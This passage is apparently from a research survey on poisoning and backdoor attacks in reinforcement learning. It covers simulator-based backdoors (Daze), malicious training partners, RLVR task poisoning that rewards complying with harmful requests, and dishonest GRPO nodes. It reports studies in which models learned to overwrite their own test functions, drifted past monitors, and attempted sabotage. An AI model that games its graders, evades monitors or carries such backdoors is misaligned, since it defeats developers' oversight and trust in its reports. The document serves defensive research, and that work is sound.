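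With $\sigma = 1$, 1% corruption and a discount factor of 0.9, the remainder is about 1, ignoring the constant. The gap in the two-action example is only 0.5, so the bound alone would not guarantee the right choice. If the rewards contain no noise, the learner can avoid this error by taking the median of the rewards for each action, which is exactly right as long as more than half of them are genuine.

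The 2025 bound gets worse if the learner rarely visits some pair of state and action. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this weakness by collecting a large batch of data before each update. The new method also tolerates false reports of the next state. In a simulated environment with 100 states and 40 actions, where 0.1–1% of rewards were $-1{,}000{,}000$, its estimates stayed close to the true values, while those of ordinary Q-learning were badly wrong. Clipping would also have limited the effect of such extreme rewards, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the method handles subtler attacks.

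Part of the improvement comes from restricting the attacker, who chooses what to insert but not when. If a learner visits some state on 1% of steps, an attacker who could choose when would need only a 1% corruption rate to falsify every reward there, and no average or median could then help. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) lets the attacker choose when, but its learner sees data for every pair of state and action at every step, so no state is rare.

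These methods also learn from data that a fixed policy collects, which removes the feedback loop that makes live attacks damaging. For learners that choose their own actions over $K$ attempts, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports a best possible loss of order $\sqrt{K} + C$, where $C$ is the total corruption of scores and transitions. With 10,000 attempts and a total corruption of 500, that loss is about 600, ignoring other factors. A robust learner's loss therefore grows in proportion to the corruption, while the two-action attacker made an ordinary learner lose 0.5 on nearly every step with very little corruption.

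### Certificates for learning from stored data

Unlike these results, COPA, a method from 2022, gives a developer a number for a particular trained network. It adapts partition aggregation by dividing up trajectories instead of images and taking a vote on every action. To certify the total reward of a game, it has to follow every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so COPA handled only the first 75 steps of the Atari game Breakout, out of 600 in a normal game. It also requires a game without randomness.

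*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead. The defense trains 50 policies with added noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that poisoning can reduce the expected total reward by at most a factor of $e^b$, where $b$ is the privacy budget for all the poisoned trajectories together. Guaranteeing at least half the reward therefore requires $b$ to be at most 0.69. The method also works in environments with randomness and with continuous actions.

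On the game Freeway, the certificate guaranteed at least half the reward with 7.17% of the 976 trajectories poisoned, or about 70. On Breakout, it guaranteed the same with 2.05% of 3,648 trajectories poisoned, or about 75. Liu and colleagues give COPA's limit on Freeway as 0.008%, but that would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in their dataset. Either the decimal point is wrong or the percentage refers to other data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

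The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison because both methods used the same logs. The table shows, for policies with similar scores, the average number of trajectories that could be poisoned without changing an action.

| Game | Method | Average score | Trajectories tolerated per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | None certified |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
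| Freeway | Liu and colleagues | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | None certified |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Liu and colleagues | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The new method was nearly six times better on Freeway but only slightly better on Breakout. Both methods lowered the score by about a sixth even without an attack. A policy certified for half the total reward can still perform well almost everywhere and fail completely in one situation, and that failure may be all the attacker wants. The next section covers attacks that make a policy fail this way only when a trigger is present.

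### From small tables to large networks

Most of the theorems require the learner to visit every state many times, which a language model can't do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of just ten tokens already make up about $10^{47}$ different states. The model has to generalise from the few it sees, so a false reward in one state changes its behaviour in others. This may help an attacker, because each false reward affects more states, or a defender, because each clean example does too. The bounds for tabular learners don't show which effect is stronger.

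Some of the defences are supported by tests on deep networks but not by proofs. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to restore damaged logs, and tests it with 30% of the data corrupted. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the observations are wrong or several kinds of error occur together. It improves the results by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. An attacker who knows about either defence might find a way around it, as attackers did with filters for supervised data.

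Defences that act on rewards before they reach the network carry over most easily to networks of different sizes, because they do not depend on network size. Examples are clipping the rewards and, if the correct score for a given rollout is always the same, taking the median of several scores. This condition holds when a fixed program checks an answer. A developer could score each rollout on three separately managed machines and use the median. An attacker who controlled one machine could not change the median, but an error in the checking program would affect all three machines.

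## Backdoors planted through simulators, observations and training partners

To plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learner, an attacker has to show it the trigger in some training states and make one action, the target action, earn the most reward in those states. Ordinary training then teaches the learner to take the target action when it sees the trigger. The attacks below differ mainly in how they make the target action the most rewarding, which determines how much of the training process the attacker has to control.

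### Fixed rewards in triggered states

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) carried out one of the first of these attacks on deep networks. While the networks learned to play Atari games, the team put a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen in a few training states. In those states, they changed the reward to +1 if the learner chose the target action and −1 otherwise.

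The punishment is as important as the reward because the training algorithm compares each action's return with the average for that state. If every action earned +1 in a triggered state, the average would also be +1 and no action would look better than the others. If only the target action earns +1, the rest earn −1, and the learner picks the target action half the time, the average is 0 and the target action looks better than average by 1.

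Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the networks choose the target action in 99–100% of triggered states across the games. In Breakout, they lost a life after about 25 consecutive states with the patch, while a normally trained network lasted 723. Without the patch, they did about as well as the normally trained one.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two attackers. The stronger one runs the training and can also overwrite the learner's actions, so that the learner tries the target action often enough. The weaker one controls only the environment's observations and rewards, but it did about as well in Breakout.

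A fixed reward can fail when later rewards are large. Suppose the attacker shows the trigger to the warehouse robot at the fork and wants it to turn left. Turning left now earns a prize of 1, while turning right earns a punishment of −1 at once and a reward of 3 a step later. The discounted total for turning right is $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$, so the robot still turns right. The attacker would need a prize and punishment of more than 1.35 each.

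Larger fixed rewards may instead lead the learner to prolong its task so it can collect more of them. For example, a reward of 40 in 0.5% of states adds an average of 0.2 per step if the learner always takes the target action. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) constructs two small environments in which fixed rewards of any size fail. The learner ignores the trigger in one and learns to do its ordinary task badly in the other.

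### During the episode or after it

TrojDRL poisons training while the learner interacts with its environment. At each step, the attacker decides whether to add the trigger, sees which action the learner takes, and sets the reward before knowing how the episode will end. BadRL, a later attack, first trains a separate network to estimate in which states the target action would do the most harm, then poisons those states. It needs fewer poisoned states than TrojDRL, but training the network requires full access to the victim's task.

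SleeperNets waits until the episode is over and edits the record before the learner trains on it. By then the attacker knows what followed each action. If $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that came after step $t$, the attacker adds the trigger to that step's observation and, in the basic form of the attack, changes its reward to

$$r_t \leftarrow \pm c - \gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1})$$

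with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. The subtraction cancels everything that happened later, so the step's total return is exactly $c$ or $-c$. With $c = 1$, the robot's right turn gets a reward of $-1 - 2.7 = -3.7$ and a total return of −1. The attacker also adjusts the reward of the step before, so that the learner has no reason to seek out or avoid triggered states.

In six simulated tasks, including driving, trading and two Atari games, SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57.2% to 99.8% and BadRL's from 0.2% to 99.3%, but the comparison used weakened versions of both. TrojDRL could not overwrite actions, and BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one.

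These attacks became more efficient, but the access they require did not become much easier to get. An attacker inside the loop has to control the environment and, if the rewards come from elsewhere, the training system too. An attacker who edits finished episodes needs access to the data stored on the training machine. The SleeperNets paper treats these as the same level of access, but a later paper from the same group says that editing episodes often takes malware that can read and write the machine's memory. Other attacks need access that is easier to get. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack through the component that holds completed rollouts, which a developer might get from an outside library. *BAFFLE* (2022) hides backdoors in datasets for offline learning, so the attacker only has to get a developer to use the data.

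Rewards as extreme as −3.7 are also easy to notice. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that the earlier attacks fail once the developer limits rewards to their natural range. In the warehouse example, clipping rewards to between 0 and 3 would turn −3.7 into 0, and the robot would go back to turning right. Their new attack, Q-Incept, is designed to work within the range, but it still has to read and change rewards.

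### A simulator that leaves rewards alone

Many robot simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward. Whoever writes such a simulator can neither see nor change the rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, developed an attack for this position, called Daze. It works as follows:

1. On a small share of steps, picked at random, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation.
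2. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the learner continues as usual.
3. If the learner responds with anything else, the simulator carries out a random action instead. It may keep doing so for several steps, during which it marks the observations so that the learner can tell it is in this "dazed" condition.

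The developer's code scores what happened in the simulation, so every reward is genuine. Suppose the simulator shows the trigger at the warehouse fork and the target action is again "left". If the robot chooses left, the trigger vanishes and the robot stays at the fork, where it can then turn right for a return of 2.7, or 2.43 after discounting for the lost step. If it chooses right while the trigger is showing, the simulator sends it left or right at random, for an average return of $(1 + 2.7)/2 = 1.85$. Choosing left therefore has the higher return when the trigger is showing, even though actually going left returns only 1.

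The robot learns that the target action is harmless because the simulator never executes it in a triggered state. After deployment, nothing cancels the action, so the robot turns left whenever it sees the trigger.

The attack relies on random behaviour being worse than the learner's own. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$V_\pi(s) > \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} Q_\pi(s,a')$$

The left side is the return from following the policy in state $s$, and the right side is the average return from taking one of the $|A|$ available actions at random and following the policy afterwards. Rathbun and colleagues assume that any policy that breaks this condition is worse than some policy that meets it, so the best policy never acts at random. They then prove that the best policy in the tampered simulator always takes the target action in triggered states and is also the best policy for the original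 task.

The assumption fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where playing at random is the best strategy. It also technically fails in a state where two routes are equally good, but the attack still works there if random actions do damage a few steps later. Most tasks worth training a robot for easily satisfy the assumption. However, the proofs are about the best possible policy, which real training only approximates.

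The table shows simulated results for learners trained with PPO. The first three tasks are in MuJoCo (a standard physics simulator), the next four are Atari games, and the last two are the team's own robot tasks.

| Task | Triggered steps | Dazed steps | Attack success rate | Clean score, poisoned agent | Clean score, normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1.0% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
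| Hopper | 1.0% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1.0% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| Intersection | 1.0% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1.0% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The largest loss on clean inputs was 11%, in the Waiter task, where scores varied a lot between training runs. Daze also worked with two other training algorithms, although one of them needed a 1% poison rate to get above 90% in Breakout.

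The MuJoCo tests marked triggered and dazed states with an artificial signal, an extra number in the observation. A learner can hardly miss it, so those three results show that the incentive works but reveal little about realistic triggers. The Atari tests used a small checkerboard in a corner of the screen as the trigger, and the two robot tasks used an object in the camera's view.

In Atari, SleeperNets still did slightly better, at 100%. In MuJoCo, Daze was far ahead of the reward-based attacks, which reached at most 65.5%, but Rathbun and colleagues had adapted those attacks to continuous actions themselves. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) altered rewards to plant a trigger that cut a Hopper agent's performance by up to 82%, while performance without the trigger fell by only about 2%. They measured lost performance, not how often the agent took a target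 action, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the low scores in MuJoCo are due more to how the older attacks were adapted than to any general weakness of reward poisoning.

### Triggers on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues moved their last two agents onto real robots with depth cameras. The first robot had to wait for another robot to cross an intersection, and the second had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. In training, the team had varied its position and size so that the backdoor would still work despite differences between the simulator and the real room.

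When the foam was in view, the first robot drove into the other one, and the second spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Without the foam, both did their jobs. This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive the move out of simulation, but it consists of videos and speed records from a few runs. The success rates in the table come from the simulator, and the team built the simulated rooms to match the real ones closely.

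Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured attack success on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that steered using a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. An attacker can place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but can't control the LiDAR readings, which differ every time. The robot may therefore never receive the exact combination of inputs it learned to react to.

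To cope with this, the team trained a diffusion model to produce many versions of the patch and randomly varied their size, brightness and contrast. They put the patches only into the 5% of training steps that most influenced the policy. The next table shows results on the real robot.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | Not measured |
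| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets had scored 100% in its own simulations, so simulated success rates are evidently poor predictors of how an attack will perform on hardware. The new attack's success rate fell to 43.4% when it used a single fixed patch instead of varied ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LiDAR readings, but varied patches should also help with ordinary changes in the camera's view. A test on a robot without LiDAR would have distinguished between the two explanations.

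The attacker in this study also has more power than the description suggests. Huang and colleagues write that the attacker can only add patches to some training images, but their algorithm also trains the policy directly to produce the attacker's steering commands whenever it sees a patch. This requires control of the training code. The 83.5% therefore shows how well a physical trigger can work after a dishonest contractor has trained the robot, but not that tampering with images is enough.

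### A training partner that loses on purpose

Some learners train by playing against or alongside other agents, which developers often download. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that such an agent can plant a backdoor using only legal moves. An earlier attack, *BACKDOORL* (2021), also used an opponent's moves as the trigger, but the attacker had to train the victim.

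The malicious partner normally plays to win. Now and then it performs the trigger, which in most of the tests meant standing still for four steps. If the victim responds by also standing still for four steps, the partner starts losing on purpose, such as by avoiding the ball in Pong or moving its head into the victim's fist in Boxing. After giving away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing well. The victim learns that standing still after the trigger earns reward, so any opponent who knows the trigger can later make it stand still.

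The partner never sees the victim's rewards or internal workings. It infers the victim's last action from changes on the screen, using a small network that was right more than 99.5% of the time. In cooperative games the incentive is reversed, so the partner plays badly when the victim does not respond as the attacker wants.

Liu and colleagues report that corrupting 3% of the victim's experience produced a trigger success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by over 80%. These are peak results from the game Boxing, with a victim whose network has a long memory. The table shows the range across two training algorithms for each game.

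| Game | Success rate, network with short memory | Success rate, network with long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 31–34% | 39–48% |
| Surround | 53–67% | 83–84% |
| Boxing | 34–35% | 87–91% |

A network with a longer memory can more easily connect standing still with the reward that follows, which would explain the difference. The fall in returns also depends on how often the opponent uses the trigger. In the best Boxing run, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only to 67.9 at 10%.

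The 3% figure is the chance, at each step of normal play, that the partner starts a trigger. Each trigger lasts four steps, so the algorithm as printed would spend about a tenth of its steps, rather than 3%, on triggers, before counting the deliberate losses.

The attack is also sometimes easier to notice than the paper claims. One Pong victim scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for a victim trained without the attack. A developer who knew what score to expect would probably investigate. At a lower rate of 1%, the score hardly changed, and the trigger still worked 33% of the time, versus 34% at the higher rate.

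### Checking simulators and partners

Each attack leaves a different kind of evidence, so a check that catches one can miss the others entirely.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during the episode | Rewards that do not match what happened |
| SleeperNets | Stored observations and rewards | Extreme rewards, records that differ from the environment's output |
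| Daze | Observations and which actions take effect | Movements that do not follow from the chosen action |
| Malicious partner | Only its own moves | A partner that plays badly after certain responses |

Clipping or recomputing rewards does not stop Daze or a malicious partner, because their rewards are all genuine. For Daze, the developer could compare the suspect simulator with a trusted one. Even if the trusted simulator is too slow for training, it can replay a sample of recorded steps from the same state with the same action. In the Atari tests, about 0.2% of steps were dazed. A random sample of 3,000 steps would contain about six dazed steps on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 0.25%.

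The timing of this check matters because the share of dazed steps generally falls during training, as the learner starts taking the target action when the trigger appears. After that, the main evidence left is the steps on which the simulator shows the trigger, receives the target action and returns an unchanged state. If the simulated robot was moving, it freezes for exactly one step, which should be fairly easy to find by checking for it.

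A developer without a trusted simulator could check whether the executed action matches the chosen one by inferring the executed action from the states before and after it, as the malicious partner does with its small network. The simulator's own log is unsuitable for this check because the simulator's author could falsify it. Liu and colleagues built the network for an attack, and neither they nor Rathbun and colleagues tested it, or comparison with a trusted simulator, as a defence.

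Domain randomisation would complicate both checks. This common practice adds random disturbances to a simulator so that a policy can cope with the real world. The disturbances can include altered images and actions, which Daze also produces, and Rathbun and colleagues expect a careful attacker to hide the attack among them. Developers could make this harder by adding the disturbances in their own code and switching off the simulator's. They would then know what each action should have done, and any discrepancy their own disturbances didn't explain would be suspicious.

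Training on a mixture of simulators may add little protection. If three quarters of the experience came from clean simulators, a poison rate of 1% would become 0.25%. Daze still had an 87% attack success rate in Hopper at 0.25%, compared with 92% at 1%. Clean simulators, like clean text, never show the trigger. They might help only if they showed a wide variety of strange objects and patterns while carrying out the learner's actions faithfully, but this is also untested.

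Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, either open-source or built in-house. They concede that inspection can fail, and they did not test how often a reviewer would find the attack.

Vetting a partner agent by watching it play is difficult because it loses deliberately only after the victim makes the response the attacker wants. In the game Surround, that response made up 0.7% of a victim's normal play. The partner's software is easier to check. The attack has to track its own rewards and switch between several modes, which Liu and colleagues say goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. A developer who accepts only network weights and runs them in trusted code would block the attack in its present form, although they expect that attackers might be able to hide these functions in the network.

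Some tests have examined variety among partners as a defense, and the results are discouraging. In a four-player game with one malicious player and two normal ones, the trigger still worked 42% of the time. In Surround, 128,000 steps of further training against normal opponents only reduced the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Developers can also test the finished agent under unusual observations, such as unfamiliar objects in view, patches on the floor or an opponent that suddenly stops moving. An agent that responds to one of these with the same action every time is worth investigating. Random tests are unlikely to find a trigger that is a precise pattern of pixels, but they are more likely to find a physical trigger, because an attacker has to make it work at many sizes and positions.

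The defences with the most testing are monitors that run alongside the deployed agent. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that backdoors leave traces in how often an agent chooses rare actions, even without the trigger. Their method uses these traces to suppress suspicious actions as they occur, and it beat earlier methods on a range of attacks. It may find fewer traces of a backdoor planted by a malicious partner, since Liu and colleagues found that their victims, when facing normal opponents, chose actions much as a normal agent does. Monitors also need to act quickly. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier defence called SHINE can identify the suspicious steps only after seeing a complete episode, which would be too late to stop a robot like the one at the intersection from crashing.

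## Automatic graders and the models that learn to exploit them

In RLVR, a program scores every answer, so there are no annotators to bribe and no reward model to corrupt. Its weak points are the tasks, the answers that training compares, and the computer that runs the grader. An attacker may be able to reach any of these. The model in training can sometimes reach them too, and may learn to raise its score without doing the task even if nobody is attacking.

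### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then works out how each answer did compared with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

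Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The table shows how these advantages change with the number of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
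|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is within its group. Suppose the model fails a certain kind of task unless it uses a trick, which it does in 1% of its answers. Only about 8% of groups of eight will contain the trick, but if just one answer in a group uses it, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantage, which would otherwise be 0.875. In the other 92% of groups, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so these groups do not discourage the trick. Once the model uses the trick in 5% of answers, a third of groups contain it, and at 20% more than four-fifths do.

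The algorithm reinforces any trick that earns the reward, whether it is the better way to reason that developers want or something harmful or dishonest. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct final result reinforces everything else in that answer.

### Poisoned tasks and a grader that works correctly

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor just by adding tasks to the training set. Their attacker can't change the grader and doesn't write any of the answers that the model learns from. Each poisoned task combines an ordinary question, such as a mathematics problem, with a harmful request and a trigger. The attacker designs the task so that a model that refuses the request also stops before answering the question. The grader checks only the answer to the question, so the model must comply with the harmful request to earn the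 reward.

If the model complies and solves the problem in two of eight tries and refuses in the other six, complying gets an advantage of +1.73 and refusing gets −0.58. The grader is working as designed, since it was built to check mathematics and the mathematics is right. The attack needs the model to comply occasionally at the start, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight refusals. Guo and colleagues therefore used other open models to find tasks with mixed outcomes. Without this selection, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 64.5% to 47.8%.

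They added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three training sets: 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. The poisoned tasks made up 1.5–2.4% of each resulting set. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger after training without and with the poison.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
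| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% → 74.4% | 13.2% → 71.6% | 13.0% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% → 67.1% | 15.5% → 61.9% | 15.2% → 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% → 64.3% | 11.0% → 60.5% | 10.8% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% → 73.2% | 25.8% → 67.1% | 25.8% → 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% → 75.7% | 11.5% → 72.9% | 11.4% → 76.3% |

The models trained without poison were given the same trigger, so these differences come from the training, not the trigger's wording. Guo and colleagues report an average safety loss of 73%, but the increases in the table average 54 percentage points. Scores on ordinary tasks and on harmful requests without the trigger barely changed. As in the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the data, and varying the amount of clean data made little difference.

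SFT needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect on the kinds of request it was trained on, but the RLVR backdoor carried over better to new kinds, such as harmful agent tasks. After training on 200 poisoned items, a 3-billion-parameter model complied with 81.9% of triggered requests of new kinds with RLVR and 38.9% with SFT. A likely reason is that SFT teaches the model to copy particular answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever ways of complying the model comes up with itself.

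The attack should be fairly easy to spot in the data. The trigger is a long set of instructions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to detect than the short triggers used in SFT attacks. A harmful request also looks out of place among mathematics problems. A developer could run every prompt through a harmful-content filter before training.

Another option is to add a safety check to the reward, so that an answer earns 1 only if it is both correct and harmless. Complying and refusing would then both earn 0 on a poisoned task, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Guo and colleagues tested neither measure. The four defences they tested act on the trained model and lowered the attack success rate by only about 10% on average.

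### Poisoned answers from other machines

Writing the answers takes most of the work in GRPO, and some projects share it among computers that belong to different people. Each computer, or node, sends its answers to the others as plain text, then scores the whole collection and updates its own copy of the model. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that a dishonest node can corrupt the others just by sending text. (The next section covers workers who send gradients instead.)

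The dishonest node sends correct answers that contain extra material. Suppose it supplies three of these answers to a group of twelve, and the honest nodes' nine answers are all wrong. Again a quarter of the group succeeds, so the poisoned answers get +1.73 and the honest ones −0.58. Every token in a poisoned answer gets the same +1.73, so training reinforces the extra material along with the correct solution. The attack therefore has the most influence on problems that the honest models cannot yet solve.

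Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks and two defences. In the main tests, four nodes trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the nodes was dishonest. One defence rejects any answer containing a token that is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. The other uses a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer, and sets the reward to zero if anything is judged malicious.

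| What the attacker adds | Effect on honest models without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A code library that the attacker may control | In over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | In about 90% of relevant answers | Failed | Model learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
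| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

The false sum passed the token check because the wrong digit was still among the 50 most likely tokens. The long answers also passed because the attacker had the trained model write many answers and picked the longest correct one, so every token was one the model might have produced. A length limit would reduce the damage, but it would also cut off legitimate answers that need the space. According to the paper's abstract, the defences stop everything except the long answers. This slightly overstates their success, since the token check also missed the false sum.

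The judge let through 3.75% of answers with the irrelevant phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. When it gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 86% of answers with the phrase. A judge more than twice as large accepted 37% of them even with reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning focused on the mathematics. None of these attacks was designed to fool the judge, but a real attacker would probably try to fool it.

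If a project has every node contribute a few answers to each prompt, an attacker with a very small share of the nodes fails. If each node instead chooses its own prompts and writes the whole group of answers, the attacker also controls what the poisoned answers are compared with. In that setup, the false-sum attack hardly weakened as the attacker's share fell. Hiding the correct answers from the nodes does not help much, because the attacker can have a model solve each problem several times and use the most common result. In two tests, this worked about as well as knowing the correct answer.

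### Models that rewrite their own tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Like poisoning, it damages training because false rewards shape the model, but the model's own behaviour produces those rewards.

In one controlled experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The grader ran the model's code and then, in the same program, called a function that contained the tests. The model could therefore replace the tests by defining a function with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could overwrite it.

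Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. Each group had 16 answers, so a successful hack had an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 answers were wrong. Within 80–100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. After training, the model hacked the tests in 79% of evaluation runs, and in another 14% it solved the problem but overwrote the test function anyway. A model trained without the loophole almost never did so.

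The researchers then tried three remedies. A penalty takes away reward when a monitor flags an answer as a hack. Screening drops flagged answers from training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that invites the model to exploit the tests, and removes it afterwards. The researchers hoped the model would link hacking to the instruction.

With a monitor that was always right, penalties cut hacking to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole. Screening did slightly worse because dropping an answer does not discourage it. Correct answers that also overwrote the test function stayed in the training data, and this behavior became more common.

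Real monitors make mistakes, and the size of the penalty then matters. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty for a flagged hack was 3. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves them with an average reward of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer received a reward of 0.5, so hacking still had a higher expected reward on hard problems, and it became the dominant behavior in one run. The catch rate times the penalty must exceed 3 for hacking to have the lower expected reward. At a catch rate of 90%, a penalty of 3.4 would have been enough by this calculation, but it would also have penalized honest answers more heavily when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

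A language model used as a judge caught most of the hacks during training, but it was right only about half the time because it also flagged many legitimate answers. Penalizing the answers it flagged still kept hacking down, but clearly reduced programming ability. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, two of the three runs ended in hacking. Inoculation prompts gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs, and the most protective prompt also reduced performance the most.

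Monitors also tended to become less accurate in the runs where hacking took over, losing about 16 percentage points between the start and the end. In one of these runs the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The runs were too few to establish that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but a developer who trains against a monitor should expect its accuracy to change.

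Reward hacking can spread beyond the environment where a model learned it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four flawed environments, one of which let the model alter the field that held its score. Models found the exploits without being told to cheat. Learning one exploit generally helped them find others, and student models trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. Doyhenard (2026), in *Learning to Cheat*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained to cheat at coding tests then attempted sabotage in about 12% of evaluation runs.

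### Learning what the grader wants

A model that cheats on one test may have learned a narrow trick, or it may have learned a general strategy of inferring what its grader rewards and doing that. The two are hard to tell apart because a model using the general strategy behaves as the developer wants whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model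 that ignores its grader should behave much the same in both cases, or follow the leaders.

The team tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
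| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The promise test compares two points in a single training run, and the o3 versions had none of the safety training that a released model gets. The test is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but it gives little information about how strong the tendency is in current products.

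The method also resembles the stated-rule backdoor of Hu and colleagues, except that its documents stated a false fact about a grader. If a model closely follows what it believes its grader rewards, someone who can plant such beliefs may be able to steer it without changing the grader. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning and were measuring this tendency in models, so we don't yet know whether a few planted web pages could do the same.

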